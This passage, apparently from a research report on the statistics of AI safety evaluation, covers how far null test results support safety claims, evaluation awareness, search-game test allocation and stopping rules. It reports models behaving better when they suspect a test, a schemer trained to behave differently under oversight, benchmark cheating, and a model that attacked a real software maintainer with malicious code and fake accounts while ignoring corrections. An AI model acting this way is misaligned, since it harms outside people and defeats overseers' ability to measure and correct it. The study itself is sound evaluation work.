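An evaluator who sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90% chance of adopting a policy of good behaviour under test, while an acceptable model always adopts one. Learning which policy the model adopted would remove only 0.05 bits on average. Tests can at best reveal the whole policy, so no number or variety of them can remove more on average. If the results did not all depend on one policy, the information from each could add up to nearly the full 0.72 bits.

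The inequality is a theorem, but we don't know whether real models fit its assumptions. Kaur raises the argument only as a possibility, noting that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. The argument does not prove that any model has a single test-time policy, or that such a policy would conceal much. If dangerous and acceptable models behave differently even when both recognise the test, the shared limit is high and testing remains informative. The limit is also an average. In the example, failures would be rare, but one confirmed failure would prove that the model is dangerous.

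The limit also does not cover evidence that bypasses the policy, which might come from tests the model does not recognise as tests, training records, logs of real work or readings of the model's internal activity. An evaluator who suspects a shared policy has a reason to move part of the budget to these sources.

### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given.

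This figure counts cases in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, which is weaker than believing it. The figure should also be compared with the rate in real use, because if the model suspected a test just as often there, the suspicion would not help it tell the two apart.

Williams and colleagues made this comparison for OpenAI's simulated deployment, in which a new model continues real conversations. The model showed evaluation awareness about as often as models do in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations, whose prompts people write or select to provoke failures. This is plausible because the user's messages are real. But the result is for chat, and agents may find more signs of a test in their simulated tools.

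How often a model appears to suspect a test also depends on how suspicion is measured. In a large simulated test that AISI ran after a security incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the suspicion, or the model may have already had it while working but not written it down.

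Anthropic also looks for suspicion in the model's internal activity. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, an evaluator cannot tell whether to adjust a measured failure rate up or down.

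### Suspicion and changed behaviour

cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is under test. Invariance matters more to a search than awareness does. A model that recognises every test but behaves as usual leaves the detection function unchanged.

The July incident shows that a model's stated beliefs may be only loosely connected to its actions. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the internet available and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

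The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If the model attacked because it believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer.

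With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. An evaluator who only questioned the model would have been wrongly reassured. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The model may have doubted the additions, since the replay was itself a simulation, but it generally accepted them in its answers.

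The large simulated test covered 100 scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or fewer. However, Anthropic's more recent models were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment evaluation, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it may do so where attacks are easier.

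A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A model that thinks its environment is fake may take actions that it would avoid if they could hurt real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness of being in a simulation, which may raise the rate of bad behaviour, from awareness of being in an alignment evaluation, which may lower it.

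In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the less familiar direction for such a gap. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed their success rates substantially. The correct objective and an incorrect one had opposite effects. An evaluator who assumed that awareness always hides failures would have corrected these results in the wrong direction.

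A newer model did change its behaviour when simply told it was in a test. In a small experiment that the author calls very tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. At 34%, an evaluator needs 8 runs for a 95% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat. At 7%, the evaluator needs 42, so awareness of the test here meant about five times as many runs, but the cheating could still be found.

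Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on audits in which suppressing one internal signal of awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing the others had much smaller effects.

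A model can also behave differently under test without saying that it suspects one. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model whose training made it behave differently under oversight. At almost every stage of training, its written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a test, so counting statements of suspicion would have made its results look trustworthy. A better check is to run the same tasks with and without a cue that they are tests, and compare the failure rates. This can miss a model that recognises both versions as tests, so finding no difference is only weak evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

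### When the target chooses where to hide

The allocation rule for a passive target assumes that the behaviour's location does not depend on the search plan. In search games, by contrast, a hider chooses the location to make detection as unlikely as possible. Richardson cites work by Isaacs, Gal and Alpern on the harder problem in which both the searcher and the hider move.

In the simplest game, the searcher can look in only one region. A look in region j finds a target there with probability a_j. The searcher picks region j with probability x_j, so the chance of finding a target hidden there is x_j a_j. A hider who knows these probabilities, but not which region the searcher will pick, chooses the region where x_j a_j is smallest.

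The searcher therefore wants the smallest of these products to be as large as possible. This happens when they are all equal to some value v. Otherwise the searcher could take a little probability from a region with a larger product and spread it over those with the smallest. If x_j a_j = v, then x_j = v/a_j. The probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

v = 1 / Σ(1/a_i)

and

x_j = (1/a_j) / Σ(1/a_i)

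The searcher looks in each region in proportion to 1/a_j.

| Detection probability, a_j | 1/a_j | Share of looks | Chance of detection if the target is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 9% | 7.3% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 18% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 73% | 7.3% |

The hider can use the same shares, hiding in the hardest region 73% of the time. A look in any region then has a 7.3% chance of success, so the searcher cannot guarantee a better chance.

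If a passive target is equally likely to be in each region, the best single look is in the easiest region, where it has a 26.7% chance of finding the target. A hider who expected this would go elsewhere and be completely safe. The game plan removes that weakness by looking mostly where a look is least likely to succeed, but it finds the passive target only 7.3% of the time.

The formula also shows which test to improve. Doubling the weakest detection probability, from 0.1 to 0.2, would raise the guarantee from 7.3% to 11.4%, while making the strongest test perfect would raise it only to 7.4%.

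### Passive target or hider?

The same idea applies to the agent that might switch off safety checks. Testers can divide hours freely, so they can guard against a hider without drawing regions at random. They give each region hours in proportion to 1/k_j, which makes the chance of detection the same everywhere. The table compares this worst-case plan with the best plan for a passive target and with a mixed plan. The mixed plan guarantees a 10% chance of detection in every region and divides the remaining hours by the passive-target rule.

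| Plan | Hours in A, B, C, D | Passive target | Target in the plan's weakest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive-target | 219.5, 161.8, 18.7, 0 | 59% | 0% |
| Mixed | 181.9, 86.4, 26.3, 105.4 | 53% | 10% |
| Worst-case | 25.8, 51.6, 64.5, 258.1 | 23% | 23% |

Most known failures do not look deliberately hidden. Mythos 5 attacked in most of AISI's simulated runs but hardly ever mentioned an alignment evaluation, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its faulty reasoning probably served to complete the task. Calculator hacking appeared in ordinary conversations. The passive-target plan is better at finding such failures, while the worst-case plan would spend 258 hours on industrial equipment to guard against deliberate hiding that may not occur.

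Failures can lie where testers rarely look even if the model has no strategy for hiding them. When developers fix the failures that tests reveal, the remaining failures tend to be where tests are weak or absent. Training may have a similar effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which models trained on synthetic documents about evaluation design scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without stating any awareness of being tested. An evaluator who reuses the same plan for every release could keep missing the same failures.

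The choice of plan therefore depends on how likely the evaluator thinks the behaviour is to lie in the plan's weakest region, for whatever reason. Of these three plans, the passive-target plan has the highest overall chance of success if that probability is below about 38%, the worst-case plan if it is above about 70%, and the mixed plan in between. The mixed plan can also be sensible below 38%, because its chance of success against a passive target is only six percentage points lower and it leaves no region untested. Severity could justify a higher minimum in some regions.

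The game also assumes that the hider chooses a region before the searcher looks. This may not hold for language models, because a model that recognises tests can wait until a test has begun to decide how to behave. If it recognises every test in every region, no division of hours guarantees any chance of detection. Unpredictable testing is therefore useful only if the model cannot easily recognise the tests.

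### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can check how recognisable their tests are by mixing the transcripts with records of real use and asking a model to tell them apart. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which frontier models did this well above chance. Models may be relying on superficial clues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes research on 37 open-weight models in which their ability to detect tests depended largely on the benchmark's format. Changing the format takes little work, so an evaluator could try it before building a new environment.

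Keeping tests secret prevents later models from learning about them in training, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. One compromise is to publish the method and the number of tests in each region, give the tests themselves to an independent reviewer, and release them once they are no longer in use.

Evaluators can also draw tests at random from a large pool and mix them in with real tasks at unpredictable times. The model can be told that some tasks are tests, as long as it cannot distinguish them from the real ones. If it cannot, and the tests are a random sample from a set of similar tasks, its failure rate on the tests is an unbiased estimate of its failure rate across that set.

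In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose making real use look more like a test. They are concerned about a model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that the situation is real. Removing all signs of a test would not expose such a model, because their absence does not prove that the situation is real. The proposal is untested, and although it might keep the model well behaved, it would not help evaluators find the fault.

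Realistic tests can cause real harm. AISI's July exercise exposed a serious failure partly because the model had access to the real internet and attacked a real maintainer. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their follow-up tests entirely in simulation, which was safer but made GPT-6 Astra's results hard to interpret. For the most harmful behaviours, evaluators may have to accept a test that the model can sometimes recognise, and assume a lower detection rate to account for this.

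Other kinds of evidence can cover part of the gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing. Monitoring real work helps because the tasks are not tests, so the model cannot correctly recognise them as tests. However, a model that knows about the monitoring may still adjust its behaviour, and the harm may already have occurred by the time a monitor catches a failure.

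## What may be claimed when nothing was found

When an evaluation finds nothing, readers need to know how good the search was. The statement "We found no evidence of dangerous behaviour" is true whether the search would almost certainly have found the behaviour or had no chance of finding it.

### Absence of evidence

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors against reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". One trial they describe compared two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the treatments differed by a clinically worthwhile amount. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence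 interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

A standard significance test also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference, so a non-significant result was about 95% likely whether or not the treatments differed. The likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the result was almost no evidence either way.

Weak results can mislead in large numbers too. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after heart attacks. Only five found a statistically significant effect, but the combined results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

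Taken literally, though, the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong. The probability that a dangerous behaviour is present, as judged before a test, equals the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding a failure would raise that probability, finding none must lower it. A null result is evidence of absence exactly when it is more likely if the behaviour is absent than if it is present, and the ratio of those two likelihoods measures how strong the evidence is.

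Suppose the experts who spent 400 hours looking for an agent that switches off safety checks had initially put the chance of this behaviour at 30%, or odds of 0.43. Their plan had a 40.6% chance of missing the behaviour if it was there. If they check every flag by hand, a null result is certain when the behaviour is absent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.406. After a null result, the odds fall to 0.17, a probability of about 15%.

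If there is a 30% chance that the tests cannot work in region A, the likelihood ratio is 0.539 and the probability falls only to about 19%. With the earlier starting point of 20%, the two results would be 9% and 12%.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer criticises the view that absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past seldom expect to find evidence, yet they argue from its absence. Brewer thinks such arguments are justified because they help researchers investigate related auxiliary hypotheses. By the likelihood ratio, a null result can count even when success was not highly expected. For example, a search with a 59% chance of finding the behaviour roughly halved the experts' suspicion when it found nothing. Brewer's suggestion is still useful here, because a careful evaluator responds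 to a null result by checking auxiliary hypotheses such as "the tests work in region A".

The evaluator should also use everything the tests revealed. If the agent repeatedly looked for ways around a safety check and then stopped, a report of "no failures" is accurate but leaves out evidence of danger.

### The rule of three

The experts' 15% is the probability that the behaviour exists. A different calculation limits how often it could occur. If each of n independent tests has probability p of showing a failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

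(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to medical readers in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who report on more than 30 patients without complications.

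If 3,000 randomly chosen uses of a model produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the result is still compatible with about 1,000 failures in a million uses. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 uses would be at most 5%. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on the prior.

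A run of 3,000 clean tests can be strong evidence against one failure rate and almost no evidence against a much lower one. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model fails at a particular rate and a 70% chance that it never fails. After the clean tests, the 30% falls to 2% if that rate is one in 1,000, but only to 24% if it is one in 10,000 and to 29.4% if it is one in 100,000.

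*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no such reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, twelve times the old agent's rate. Even if the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react. A developer who claims that a new model is safer than its predecessor after a similar number of tests without a failure has equally little support.

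Prior knowledge can greatly change the bound. Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure beforehand that its risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule's bound.

Even supposedly neutral priors give different results, and the differences are largest when there are no failures. After ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors is used. An evaluator who reports a probability should therefore state the prior as well.

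An upper bound can also give false reassurance if someone uses it as an estimate. In one screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, a researcher's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the false positive rate was the rule of three's upper bound, 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. If it was the best estimate, one in 14,000, the chance was about 5%, so the apparently cautious figure made the danger look smaller. An evaluator who uses an upper bound for a grader's false alarm rate could dismiss a genuine flag in the same way.

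### How far a clean result can shift belief

The rule of three limits a single rate. Kaur instead calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between a dangerous rate, p, and an acceptable one, rp. Kaur usually sets r at 0.5, because safety reports most often claim to have halved a rate. The likelihood ratio for n clean prompts is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. Evidence of danger and evidence of safety have separate ceilings. A harmful answer to every prompt would be overwhelming evidence of danger, but that possibility doesn't make a clean result stronger evidence of safety. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest evidence of safety is a result with no failures, so the safety ceiling is the value of Λ at the largest n the budget allows. Rescoring or regrouping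 the same results cannot raise it.

With 520 prompts, a dangerous rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. A clean result would reduce a 30% suspicion only to 25%. To multiply the odds by a chosen fraction τ, such as 0.1 for a tenfold reduction, the evaluator needs approximately

n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The table gives Kaur's exact figures for the number of clean, independent prompts needed at four dangerous rates.

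| Aim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Reduce the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Reduce the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

False certification means a model with the dangerous rate produces a clean result by luck. Its row applies the rule of three in reverse. The other rows compare the dangerous rate with half that rate.

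Each tenfold fall in the dangerous rate requires about ten times as many prompts, so any budget limits the lowest rate an evaluator can usefully test for. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the dangerous rate is above about one in 72,000. The evaluator can calculate before starting how many prompts are enough for rates above the limit, but for lower rates no set of independent prompts within the budget provides that much evidence, however varied the prompts are. Kaur recommends that evaluators in this position stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

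Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because nobody has reliable rates for such dangers. Whether a category lies below the boundary also depends on the scoring rule. A grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will record a higher rate, which may put the category above the boundary, but the conclusion then applies to the broader set of answers that the grader counts.

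Kaur shows that with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the dangerous rate is above about 0.13%. This is easy to misread, because the two results can both favour the safer hypothesis. If the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of 14, and a single failure shifts them the same way by a factor of 7. The evaluator would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so even one failure is fewer than expected at either rate.

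A test that finds nothing cannot outweigh proof that a model is capable of a harmful act. Kaur treats capability as a separate question. One reproduced example is strong evidence against the claim that a model cannot produce a certain output, but finding no examples is weak evidence for that claim when the output would be rare anyway.

### Eight benchmarks and their sample sizes

Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% when the rate of harmful answers is 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed when it is 0.1%. A model that gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313. To meet the same standard for a rate of one in 100,000, even the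 largest suite would have to be about 140 times as large.

Comparing two models' rates takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. An evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites each have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting that fall. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that a model's rate is probably below 1% but too small to show that a new model has halved the old one's rate.

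The audit took only the sample size from each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all. Kaur acknowledges that published rates are sparse and that the exact percentages depend on these assumptions, but expects the contrast between 1% and 0.01% to hold. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, checks whether a model wrongly refuses 250 harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. A perfect score on either would not put an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. The audit is a useful check on what these sample sizes could support, but it does not rank the suites by quality. Kaur claims no new mathematics, since the calculation for zero failures dates from 1983.

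### Telling dangerous models from acceptable ones

The calculation also applies to red-teaming by experts or automated attackers. Let q_1 be the probability that a procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q_0 the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. If n independent repetitions find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q_1) / (1 − q_0)]^n

Suppose a red-teaming campaign has a 90% chance of success against a dangerous model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a dangerous response, to reduce the odds as much if a dangerous model gives such responses to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%.

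Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by only a third, and five independent failures provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If both probabilities are 90%, a failed campaign provides no evidence. The attack success rate against dangerous models is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much evidence a null result provides.

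These numbers are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns. An evaluator can estimate q_1 with a positive control, but q_0 is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. A cautious evaluator can use an upper limit for q_0, which makes the null result weaker evidence. If the model recognises tests that the control did not, the true q_1 is lower than the measured one, and the null result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

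The number of independent tests needed grows in proportion to 1/p. Kaur names one finding that would change the conclusion, which is an adaptive method that needs fewer tests in the rare cases. The subset simulation described earlier suggests that such a method is possible where a score rises gradually towards the failure, since each further tenfold step towards rarer long responses added 900 evaluations instead of multiplying the number by ten.

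### What weakens a null result

All these sample sizes assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than a new kind of prompt would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

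Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose an evaluator tests 25 versions of each of 120 templates, or 3,000 prompts, and finds no failures, in a case where ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 880. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.34% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent prompts. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in this rule is only approximate. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates, gives a bound of about 0.2% here.

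Evaluators also need to count failures and tests in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw such a response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20. That number matters more to users, because they receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result with an exact count of both harmful cases and tests, and none with the information needed to correct for clustering.

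Adaptive red-teaming can lead to a more serious counting error. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests. If ten experts each do this separately and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 26%. Treating the prompts as 1,000 independent tests would give an unjustified bound of 0.3%. To count as a repetition, a campaign must start afresh, with a different expert or random seed and no shared notes.

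Failures that the grader misses also raise the bound. If the grader catches a share s of true failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(ns). The automated grader in Broadwater and Broadwater's study had 76% recall. At that recall, 3,000 independent clean tests give a bound of 0.13%. Including the clustering from the example above raises the bound to between about 0.27% and 0.45%, depending on the method.

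The hardest weakness to correct is a difference between the tests and real use. We can't use a clean result to set an upper limit on how often failures happen in situations the tests leave out, such as the ordinary English tasks missing from the office agent's test plan.

Kaur compared the wording of the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with that of 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The result does not prove the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur cites attacks that get round a model's refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense, in another language or in code.

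Evaluators can make a more definite claim when they draw their tests from real use. Before checking their results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Later evidence can refute this hypothesis because it specifies a population, a kind of behaviour and a rate. It covers only conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

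### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers who certify safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. A frequently quoted requirement for systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

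They then calculate what can be learned from perfect operation. Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer has no useful prior knowledge of that rate. After t_0 hours without a failure, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without one is

t_0 / (t_0 + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of failing within the next t_0 hours. An observer can say that it will probably run for a billion hours only after watching it run for a billion already. On the same assumptions, a language model that has completed 3,000 tasks without failure has an even chance of completing another 3,000, but only a 0.3% chance of completing a million.

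A strong prior can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

A developer's good record justifies only modest prior confidence that its next product will be safe. If an observer starts with no opinion about a development method and all n products built with it have met their safety requirement, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This calculation assumes that the next product is similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a new AI model that can do things its predecessors could not.

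Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

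Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the limit. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the record of another program and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

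Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. With 10,000 copies, a billion one-minute tests would take about ten weeks. Faster computers have also made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted when they looked back at their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The main doubts then concern the test environment and the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether an output is correct. For a language model, the oracle is the grader, which is likely to be less reliable than an oracle that checks a number against a specification.

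Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that no test can support a failure rate below some fixed figure. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They separate two claims that safety standards often confuse: that a system's failure rate is below some figure, and that it has no faults of the relevant kind. Failure-free testing directly supports the first claim. Good development practice is evidence for the second, although they found little hard data on how well it works.

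### Matching the wording to the evidence

Evaluators can make their conclusions more precise by choosing words that match what they did. The wordings below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, with example figures.

| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Not observed in these tests" | A record of the model version, safeguards, regions, number of tests and grader |
| "Not observed by a procedure that finds this behaviour at least 60% of the time" | Repeated runs of the whole procedure on several positive controls, with the lowest detection rate and its confidence interval |
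| "Less likely than before testing: 15%, down from 30%" | A stated prior, the chance of a miss in each region, the false alarm rate, and an allowance for doubts that several tests share |
| "Attackers like these succeed in fewer than one campaign in ten, with 95% confidence" | At least 29 failed campaigns, each starting afresh with a different attacker |
| "Occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 uses of this kind, with 95% confidence" | About 3,000 clean tests drawn at random from a stated population of uses, and more if the tests are clustered or the grader misses cases |
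| "Unlikely to exist" | A stated low probability that holds under several reasonable priors, a high chance of detection in every region with much weight, an allowance for unlisted behaviours, and reason to believe that the model behaves the same when it is not under test |

The third wording suits the experts in the four-region example. They should give both 15% and 19%, explain that the difference comes from the doubt about region A, and state that they did no testing on industrial equipment. They cannot claim a maximum failure rate, because their tests were targeted.

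Suppose the experts say "unlikely to exist" only when the probability is below 5%. Starting from 30%, they would have to find nothing in a search that had an 88% chance of finding the behaviour if it existed. If their detection rates are right, that search would take about 1,700 hours, more than four times their budget. About 230 of those hours would be spent on industrial equipment. How low the probability has to be before a developer releases a model is a separate decision.

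If there is a 30% chance that the tests cannot work in region A, no amount of the same testing would be enough, because even unlimited clean results in all four regions would leave a 6% chance that the agent switches off safety checks. Adding the second kind of test described earlier for region A would lower this minimum to about 2% if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, or about 4% if there is a 20% chance that the agent recognises the simulation in both tests.

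## Deciding when to stop testing

An evaluator may stop testing because the budget has run out, because another hour of testing is not worth spending, or because the evidence is good enough for the decision at hand. The experts who spent 400 hours testing whether an agent switches off safety checks stopped because they had no hours left, which is a legitimate reason to stop but not evidence that the agent is fit for release.

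A report should give the reason for stopping, especially if a launch date cut the testing short. Talokar and colleagues point out that attackers may reach similar final success rates against two models but need more attempts against one. If the evaluator stops early, that model looks safer than it would have after a full test. They measure this difference in speed with the area under the discovery curve, which is larger when failures appear sooner.

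### When another hour costs more than it is worth

The chance that the next hour finds the behaviour is

h = (probability that the agent has it) × (posterior weight of the region) × (detection rate there)

If finding the behaviour before release is worth V hours of testing, another hour pays for itself when V is greater than 1/h.

The experts initially put the chance that the agent has the behaviour at 30%, and 400 hours of testing without finding it lowered that to about 15%. If the agent has the behaviour, another hour of testing on software projects, company databases or customer accounts has about a 0.14% chance of finding it. Multiplying 15% by 0.14% gives h = 0.02%, so the hour is worthwhile only if finding the behaviour is worth more than about 4,900 hours of testing, or roughly $1 million at $200 an hour. For an hour on industrial equipment, h is only 0.004%, so finding the behaviour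 there would have to be worth more than about 27,000 hours.

h keeps falling as long as the experts find nothing. The table shows how long they should continue for different values of V, assuming that a find is worth the same in every region and that the detection rates are right.

| Value of a find, in hours of testing | Stop after | Chance of finding the behaviour by then, if it is there |
|---|---|---|
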